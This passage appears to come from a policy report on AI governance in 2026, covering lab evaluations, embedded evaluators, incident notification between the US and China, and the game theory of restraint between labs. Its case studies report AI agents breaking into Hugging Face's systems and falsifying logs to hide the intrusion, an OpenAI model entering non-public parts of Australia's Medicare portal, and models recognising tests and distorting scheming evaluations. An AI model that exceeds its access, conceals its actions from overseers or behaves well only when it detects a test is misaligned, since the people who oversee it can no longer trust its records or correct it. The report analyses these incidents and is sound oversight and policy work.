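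OpenAI's half covered how well Claude respected the order of authority among its instructions, resisted attempts to talk it out of its rules, and avoided deception and invented facts. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more mistakes. Which company's models did better depends on whether unanswered questions or wrong answers are worse, and a lab that accepted the other's data would still have to decide that for itself.

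The labs used different tests, so the two reports can't be combined into a ranking. The models they tested were already on sale, and no release depended on the results. By the time the labs published their reports, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. The labs were also direct competitors, which gave each a motive to be harsh, although a lab that expects a report on its own models at the same time may prefer to be polite.

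Still, each lab trusted the other enough to relax some safeguards and let the other publish its findings, which is decent evidence that they recognised each other as competent developers. They shared results, but neither accepted the other's in place of its own. OpenAI described the purpose as exposing each lab's models to new and challenging scenarios, which supplements existing tests rather than replacing them.

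### Evaluators inside the labs

A year later the same two companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic made the commitment first, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried a small version. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise from 21 July to 11 August in which METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company-issued devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards,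 but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what it had removed.

METR got much better terms from Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors by 15 October. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted.

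On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to the promise of independent assessment it made in the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table shows what the two labs had arranged by late November.

| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
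| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests, including whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access than METR; Anthropic pays for the work |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
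| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the teams. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as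 thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but observes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the terms a step back from Altman's pledge.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Because it did not argue that outsiders should be kept out of labs, its reply supports the norm under the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, though the complaints came from researchers and journalists. The critics quoted in these reports do not include Anthropic, whose own arrangement with METR made the contrast obvious.

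Apollo's terms are a sensible compromise between secrecy and candour. Apollo can't publish what employees told it in conversation unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least learn where the evidence has gaps. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

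Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty raises a more serious concern about financial independence than chemical testing does. Accenture, which owns Faculty, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. A chemical laboratory also depends on its clients for money, but government inspectors can audit its studies, whereas nobody yet audits Faculty's work in this way.

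METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, making it the closest thing they have to a shared auditor. If it examined the same questions at each lab with the same access, Anthropic could read METR's report on OpenAI and roughly understand its findings. At present, one report would cover a company's risks and practices, while the other would cover a single training run. The companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. This risk is probably manageable, since accounting firms routinely audit competitors under confidentiality rules, but neither lab has promised to rely on an assessor's findings about the other.

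### Why results are hard to transfer

Even with goodwill and a common auditor, AI test results would be harder to transfer between countries than chemical ones. The German weedkiller is the same substance when it reaches Japan, but a lab can alter a model after the evaluation without changing its name. One name may also cover several versions from the start. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final version and another that OpenAI called "railfree", presumably because it lacked the usual guardrails. A result for one version may be a poor guide to the other, or to the finished product with its filters switched on. A foreign authority would need to confirm which version the evaluator had tested, and for a closed model only the lab can provide the means to do that.

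Test results also depend on the tools and instructions a model is given. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. The same model may achieve far more as an agent, with software that lets it run programs and correct its mistakes. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up that software for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator without such help might underestimate a model in good faith.

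METR also had trouble with scoring. It wanted to measure how long a software task the model could complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The result depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and how it treated attempts where the model cheated. So one evaluator could get several defensible numbers for the same model and tasks. An agreed guideline could fix this by setting one convention, even a slightly arbitrary one.

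No convention will help much if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have distorted the results, so some of the improvement could have occurred because the model recognised the tests. In at least seven English-language runs of the third joint exercise, the agent appeared to know that its surroundings were simulated.

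Having somebody else repeat a test, the usual remedy for doubtful results, is less reliable when models can recognise tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises one, ten institutes could agree on its score and all be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research makes the broader point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

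Secrecy makes all these problems harder to check. If an evaluator publishes its test questions, developers could train the next model on them, which may spoil the test. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks might also help an attacker. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result, but accepts that they should withhold the most sensitive details. Companies also limit what evaluators publish. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post.

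Chemical companies also have trade secrets, but the OECD system still works because government inspectors can audit a study on everyone else's behalf. AI evaluation has no such inspectors. A new industry body plans to certify auditors, but that would cover only part of what such inspectors do. The Paris Call's plan to publish results in a common format would help people compare conclusions, but it exempts sensitive findings, which are often the ones another government would most want to check.

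The problem is worst between the United States and China. A convincing report on a model's ability to attack power grids would have to explain what the model did, and neither government wants to give the other that explanation. Bessent's proposal for their next meeting, an exchange of good testing practices, would largely avoid this problem because the two governments would share only methods.

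## Telling others when something goes wrong

The United States and China can exchange testing methods without sharing their results, but after an accident on one side, the other needs to hear about it quickly. Warning each other is less demanding for rivals than accepting each other's tests, because they don't have to agree on how dangerous a model is or stop building it. But they need to arrange more than a phone number for warnings to arrive in time.

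### What a duty to notify consists of

Suppose a chemical plant stands upstream of a town that drinks from the river, and the owner promises to warn the town of spills. The plant needs instruments that can pick up a leak (detection) and a rule about how large a leak must be to report (a threshold), since the town would soon ignore warnings if the plant called about trivial spills. The night shift must know whom to call, and that person must be reachable at night (a named recipient). The warning has to arrive before the contaminated water reaches the town (a deadline). The owner will hesitate to call if the town might pass the plant's recipes to a competitor (protection of the information). And the waterworks must know what to do when it gets a warning, such as closing its intake (a response).

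The threshold and the protection of information cause most of the arguments, because they determine how much each side gives away. Other fields have found workable answers to both. Under the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, revised in 2005, officials ask four questions about an unusual event: whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the state must notify the organisation within 24 hours. Officials can still answer dishonestly, but they can't claim that they didn't know the criteria.

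To reduce pilots' fear of reporting mistakes, American aviation has them report to NASA, which cannot punish them. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses for the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The regulator gives up some punishments but learns about many mistakes it would otherwise never have heard about.

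### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the staff at first suspected their own reactor. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about the radiation and got no useful answer. The Soviet state news agency announced the accident in a few sentences that evening. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on reporting radioactive releases the year before, but they were voluntary.

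Governments then agreed on a binding text unusually quickly. They adopted the *Convention On Early Notification Of A Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. The convention has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

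A state that has a nuclear accident must notify the IAEA and any states that may be physically affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then whatever it knows about the cause, the weather and the measured radiation. Each party names a contact point available day and night. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence. The sender must answer follow-up questions as far as it reasonably can.

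The duty is much weaker in defining when it applies. It covers accidents whose release crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The text sets no radiation threshold, so the state that has the accident is the first to judge whether it must tell anyone. It must do so "forthwith", but the text sets no limit in hours. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have all said that they would report them voluntarily. There are no inspections to find unreported accidents, and no penalties.

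In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and nobody could make it open the plant to outsiders. Because the concentrations over Europe were too low to harm anyone, Russia could also have argued that even a real accident fell below the threshold for reporting. It disputed the facts without challenging the duty to report, which weakens the rule less than openly rejecting it would.

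The convention relies mostly on the fact that radiation can be detected across borders. A government that hides a large radioactive release knows that its neighbours' instruments will probably find it within days, as Swedish instruments did after Chernobyl. An intrusion by an AI agent also leaves evidence, but the victim may detect the break-in without being able to tell whose model was responsible or whether a person ordered the attack.

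### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The U.S. and Chinese governments published nearly identical sentences about the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both governments have therefore committed in writing to creating the channel, but they have made no written commitment to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

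Little else is settled. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, but neither of the published sentences contains that limit. Bessent has since described the channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On that description, the duty to notify falls on the state the model came from, as it does in the nuclear convention.

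| Part | Nuclear convention | US-China channel, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Each state's own responsibility | No published arrangement |
| Threshold | A release that could matter for safety in another state | A "serious" incident, undefined |
| Recipient | Contact points open day and night, and the IAEA | No published contact or staff |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Swiftly, by Bessent's account |
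| Protection of information | The sender can provide information in confidence | No published rule |
| Response | The sender answers follow-up questions | No published procedure |

#### What should count, and who would know

Three specialists who spoke to VOA gave different views on which incidents would call for one country to notify the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people, property or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks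 that use AI. She also thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons or something similarly critical.

Triolo's trigger depends on what the agent did, and Chan's on how much damage followed. An agent that enters a hospital's network and leaves without breaking anything would meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's. Chan's threshold would spare both governments many trivial calls as agents become more common, but it would also exclude near misses, which let governments learn with the least harm. Sisson's second category is awkward for this kind of channel because a government might well warn a rival that criminals had obtained one of its country's models, but it would hardly report an attack of its own.

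Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules that require the major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, because neither can pass on what its own labs haven't told it. Some laws now contain such duties, but a threshold agreed between the two governments would work only if the domestic thresholds were at least as strict. If American labs had to report only incidents that caused deaths, the US government would often be unable to warn China about less serious ones. Triolo also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes or in new regulators.

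#### Who would pick up

The two governments' AI talks are part of their trade negotiations. The first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the Chinese side. Both have easy access to their presidents, which is valuable. But a treasury is an odd place to send an urgent technical alert, especially overnight, and problems in the trade talks could disrupt the channel.

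The armed forces have separate arrangements. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* relays a South China Morning Post report that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. According to the same report, Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline, but have made little use of it since.

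So the habit of answering probably matters more than the equipment. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis arrives. Routine calls about small incidents would be a good way to build one, which favors a threshold closer to Triolo's than to Chan's. Secrecy is again the obstacle. Triolo says the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and a report explaining how an agent got into a network also reveals to the recipient what the agent can do.

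#### Whether it has opened

Neither government is known to have announced that the channel is working. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up, and a week later EconoTimes found no public account of who would staff it, what would qualify for a report or what should follow one. The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November didn't settle these questions. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump gave no details of his "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

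On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next session of the dialogue as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and said that both sides had confirmed it. By the end of the month there was no public report that the session had taken place, so that newspaper is the only source for the date. A delay of a few weeks would be unremarkable, since the nuclear convention took five months even though the Chernobyl disaster was recent.

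### Warnings between labs

Labs can also warn one another directly, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an information-sharing agreement.

The agreement covers flaws that outsiders could exploit, such as a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. It also covers threats, such as an attempt to steal or tamper with a model, and worrying capabilities, such as an unexpected ability to do something that could cause large-scale harm. Members have a selfish reason to tell each other about flaws. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) found that strings of text developed to defeat the safeguards of open models often worked on several companies'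 commercial chatbots too. A lab that learns of such a string from a rival can block it before anyone tries it.

Very little is public about how the members use the agreement. The Forum describes the categories but publishes no running count of warnings, and outsiders can't tell whether a given incident was shared under the agreement. The firms have a good reason to keep the content of a warning private, since publishing a flaw could help people exploit it. That reason doesn't apply to the number of warnings or how long members took to send them. The agreement is good evidence that six American rivals consider one another worth warning, but weak evidence that they actually send warnings.

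The agreement's membership is also narrow. No Chinese lab signed it in 2025, and neither did xAI or Mistral. It covers dangers to and from frontier models as their developers see them, so it provides no way to notify outsiders whose systems a model has broken into, such as Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The order in which people found out about the attack is more interesting than the length of any one delay.

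- **11 to 13 July:** agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attack Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses that it has suffered an attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moves to contain them.
- **26 August:** OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the incident.

Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the incident four days before OpenAI, the developer, knew it had anything to disclose. Sweden also raised the alarm first after Chernobyl, but in that case Moscow already knew about its reactor while staff at Sweden's Forsmark plant were still searching for a leak. Hugging Face's announcement may have prompted OpenAI to look at its own agents, though the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

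If OpenAI had been required to tell any victim within 24 hours of discovering an intrusion, it could have complied by calling on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, when the call would have been of little use for stopping anything. Most breach-reporting laws count from discovery (the EU's data protection rules, for instance, allow 72 hours) because it seems unfair to punish a company for not reporting what it didn't know. That excuse is weaker for a lab whose own agents are running in its own evaluation, since nobody else is better placed to notice. But the agents made noticing harder by falsifying logs to try to conceal their activity, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. A duty to notify therefore does little without a duty to monitor, and those monitoring have to assume that the agents' own records may be false.

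Both companies in this case operate in the United States and had every reason to settle the matter quietly. The incident would have been worse if the target had been a Chinese state bank instead of Hugging Face. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche worries that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In that case, Washington could not honestly have given that assurance from 16 to 20 July, because the lab had not yet connected the attack to its agents. American officials could only have said that they knew of no order to attack and were looking into it.

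A call like that has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised "or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, either side could call before it understood what had happened. As Bessent described it, the AI channel is for incidents involving a government's own models, which seems to require the caller to know already whose model it was. The July timeline suggests that the first useful call would often be a question from the victim, and that the other government would need a way to put it to its labs within hours.

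### The Medicare portal

The second case concerns a government, and the delay was much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on the country's public health insurance scheme. The model was in an internal training and evaluation exercise at the time, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government received a report of the access on 10 September, 84 days later.

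The Hugging Face attack happened in the middle of that period. OpenAI published its account of the July attack on 26 August, 69 days after the Australian access began and 15 days before the government heard of it. Either OpenAI had not yet recognised the access, in which case detection had failed for a second time that summer, or it had and was still deciding what to do. The 84-day count doesn't show which, because it starts at the intrusion, and only the time after discovery counts as a delay in telling the government.

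OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients or clients, which would make the incident much less serious. A threshold like Chan's, based on serious harm, would not have required a report, while Triolo's would have required one immediately. The lower threshold is the right one for the owner of a system. Australian officials would want to know that something had got through their defences even if it took nothing, so that they could close the gap before somebody less careful found it. They would also want to check OpenAI's account themselves, which a late report can make difficult because organisations often keep access logs for only a limited time.

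OpenAI's delay does not clearly break any promise it had made. In 2023 it promised at the White House to share information about risks with governments, but that text set no deadline and did not mention foreign governments whose systems a model had entered. Australia had no agreement with the company that named a contact or a number of days. The Paris Call's promise of early warning came two months after the report. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, both signed it, but it also sets no deadline.

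OpenAI's admission at a later hearing in Sydney may not mean that it accepted a duty to tell Australia. A company can admit that its model got in and that 84 days went by, and even regret the delay, without thinking that anyone had a right to better. It accepts a duty only if it grants that the Australian government was entitled to hear sooner and had grounds for complaint when it didn't. Hart draws the same distinction between an observer who only records how a group behaves and the members who accept its rules.

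OpenAI's conduct supports a modest version of that duty. Its decision to report the intrusion suggests it thought the Australian government had a legitimate interest in the matter, though fear that the story would come out anyway could also explain the report. The delay is evidence against a stronger duty. If OpenAI thought it owed Australia prompt notice, it either fell far short of its own standard or had not yet worked out what "prompt" meant. A published deadline, counted from discovery, would commit OpenAI to a definition and give the next affected government a specific commitment to cite.

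## Restraint that depends on what rivals do

A lab that holds back a model risks losing customers, staff and its place at the frontier, whereas one that reports an accident late risks embarrassment. How much a lab loses by holding back depends on what its rivals do in the meantime, so it may race even though it would prefer everyone to wait. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives fairly exact conditions under which selfish rivals can still hold back.

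### Restraint backed by retaliation

Suppose two labs each release a new model every few months. Each time, both choose between restraint (finishing an agreed set of safety work before release) and racing (skipping it). If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains on the other and both run more risk. If only one races, it takes most of the market and gets 5, and the other gets 0.

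This is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab gets more by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Two selfish labs that meet only once will therefore both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

If the labs expect to meet again, each can threaten to retaliate. In the simplest version, a lab shows restraint until its rival races once, and then races forever. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., or 3/(1 − d). A lab that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if d is 0.5 or more. The standard formula for this threshold is (T −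 R)/(T − P), where T (temptation) is the payoff from racing alone, R (reward) the payoff from mutual restraint and P (punishment) the payoff from mutual racing. Here that gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

Like impatience, the chance that there will be no next round lowers d. A lab might go bankrupt, or a rival might win first. Suppose a lab values next round's money at 95% of today's but sees a 40% chance that the present round will settle the contest. Its d is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, which is just enough.

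Restraint is harder to sustain if cheating can stay hidden. A lab that cheats collects 5 in each of the k rounds before its rival notices and retaliates, so restraint now requires d^k ≥ 0.5. This means the lab must care at least half as much about the round in which retaliation starts as it does about today. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, d must be at least 0.71, and for four rounds it must be at least 0.84. Our lab with a d of 0.57 fails this test at two rounds, since 0.57² is about 0.32. Rivals can therefore sustain restraint without a court or regulator if they detect cheating quickly, but even fairly patient rivals may fail to do so if detection is slow.

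Permanent retaliation is a crude threat, and not a very believable one, because the lab that carries it out also gets 1 instead of 3 for ever. If it mistook a routine training run for cheating, the bargain would end even though no one had cheated. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments with these same four payoffs. The winner was a milder strategy called tit for tat, which starts with restraint and then copies whatever the other player did last. But a lab facing tit for tat can alternate between racing and restraint, and it gains more this way than by steady restraint unless d is at least two-thirds, so tit for tat requires somewhat more patient rivals than permanent retaliation does.

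### Restraint that depends on trust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would most like to race alone. A lab that fears losing control of its models might not, since winning the market is less attractive if the winning model may cause a catastrophe. If each lab values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraint alone at 0, the labs are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt.

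| This lab | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Restraint | 5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 2 |
| Restraint | Races | 0 | 0 |

Nobody needs to punish anyone in this game, because a lab that expects its rival to wait does best by waiting too. But each lab has to be confident enough that the other will wait. If p is the probability that the rival waits, the expected payoff is 4p for waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing, so waiting is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Two labs that both want to wait will therefore both race if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to wait.

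More rivals make this worse. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, and one defector is enough to spoil the result. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, about 66%, which is slightly too low.

Promises help less than one might hope. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a game like this even a player who intends to race wants the other to show restraint, because racing alone yields 3 and mutual racing only 2. Sincere and insincere labs would therefore both announce that they favour restraint. A lab can give better evidence by making a sacrifice that an insincere lab would avoid, or by letting outsiders watch.

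### What a decisive lead does

Both calculations assume that the loser of one round can compete in the next. Many people in AI doubt this, because a lab whose models help to build their successors might gain a permanent lead. If the payoff for racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma were 21 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.9 to sustain restraint. If the lead were permanent, the loser could no longer retaliate, and no amount of patience would sustain restraint.

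The assurance game deteriorates more gradually. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 3.5, a lab needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At 4 it needs to be certain, and above 4 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The same two labs can therefore move from one game to the other just by revising their estimates of how much the winner will gain.

Although the prospect of a decisive lead encourages labs to race, a lab that already has a comfortable lead risks little by being cautious. A lab that is a year ahead can spend three months on safety and still be ahead afterwards, even if no other lab does the same.

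A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, combines several of these factors in a model of a two-player race. They are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on the values of these factors, both players pause, both race, or both would like to pause but fear that the other will exploit it. In a fourth case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting off its supply of chips doesn't end it. The two-player model leaves out the crowding problem above, but it shows that the two sides can face different incentives.

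None of this shows which game the real labs are in. Their leaders mostly talk as if it were an assurance game. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* declares that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. President Trump talks as if it were a prisoner's dilemma with a decisive prize, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." Aumann's point is a reason to discount the labs' statements somewhat. But their leaders may also be sincere and still race, because they work in a country whose president believes the prize is decisive and they have no good way to check on each other. The labs' written promises and pauses are better evidence than their leaders' speeches.

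### Promises with an exit

Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that its safety policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. It made this pledge without waiting for rivals to do the same, and in ordinary competition it was supposed to pause even if they kept training. However, it reserved the right to loosen its rules if someone else was about to cause a catastrophe by scaling recklessly.

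Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it would delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had "a significant lead". Anthropic had promised to accept the outcome in the bottom row of the table, but decided that this outcome helped nobody. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

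Chris Painter of METR found the reasoning understandable but worried that, without fixed tripwires, danger might rise gradually and never reach a moment that alarmed anyone. Another problem is that Anthropic's promise to delay depends on how far ahead it is, and a rival can shorten that lead while behaving responsibly. Anthropic would be released from the promise if a careful competitor caught up, but not if a reckless one stayed a year behind. The condition may be sensible self-protection, but it gives rivals little reason to be careful.

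By June Anthropic had also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. In Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer recalls dismissing this at the time as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a bit unfair, because in an assurance game this is exactly the promise a sincere lab should make. If all the labs made it and believed each other, they could all stop. But nobody is responsible for declaring the condition met, so each lab can wait indefinitely for the others to slow down.

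When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm than before. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

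The last proviso keeps OpenAI's safeguards from becoming the weakest, but it allows safeguards to weaken across the whole group. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 on some scale and a rival drops from 8 to 3. OpenAI may then drop to 4 and still keep its word. Stelling and colleagues had this sort of decline in mind when they warned against measuring one's own risk relative to competitors. The clause also depends on OpenAI being able to find out what its rivals are doing. Nineteen months later, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards. If it can't tell, it can't invoke the clause fairly or be confident that restraint is safe.

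### The pauses of 2026

The labs held back several times in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models, which it was preparing for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security, at what it calls "a real competitive cost".

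Anthropic's main pause came later. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. According to Tech Trenches, he also introduced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

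These pauses followed accidents in which the companies' own models had broken into other firms' systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the accidents. Each lab therefore had reasons to stop that had nothing to do with its rivals. Neither made its pause conditional on a rival's pause or said it would resume because a rival had resumed, so the pauses were unilateral caution. They suggest that the bottom row of the table is less terrible than Anthropic feared in February, at least for a few weeks and for labs near the front, but they don't show that either lab can get the other to wait.

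It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay became news, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. However, Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the business risks in its October prospectus. A company can face legal claims over a false prospectus, so the delay was probably real. Tech Trenches concedes this, and objects mainly that Anthropic alone decides when the pause has achieved its purpose.

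The same commentary describes an earlier case in which holding back may have done more to weaken a developer's position. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, the delay reduced the lead that Anthropic's February policy had made a condition of further restraint.

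The promise to host embedded evaluators, which OpenAI matched on the day Anthropic made it, is closer to reciprocity. Although neither lab had to accept a slower schedule, OpenAI acted because its rival had, in public and without a government order.

### Amodei's three steps

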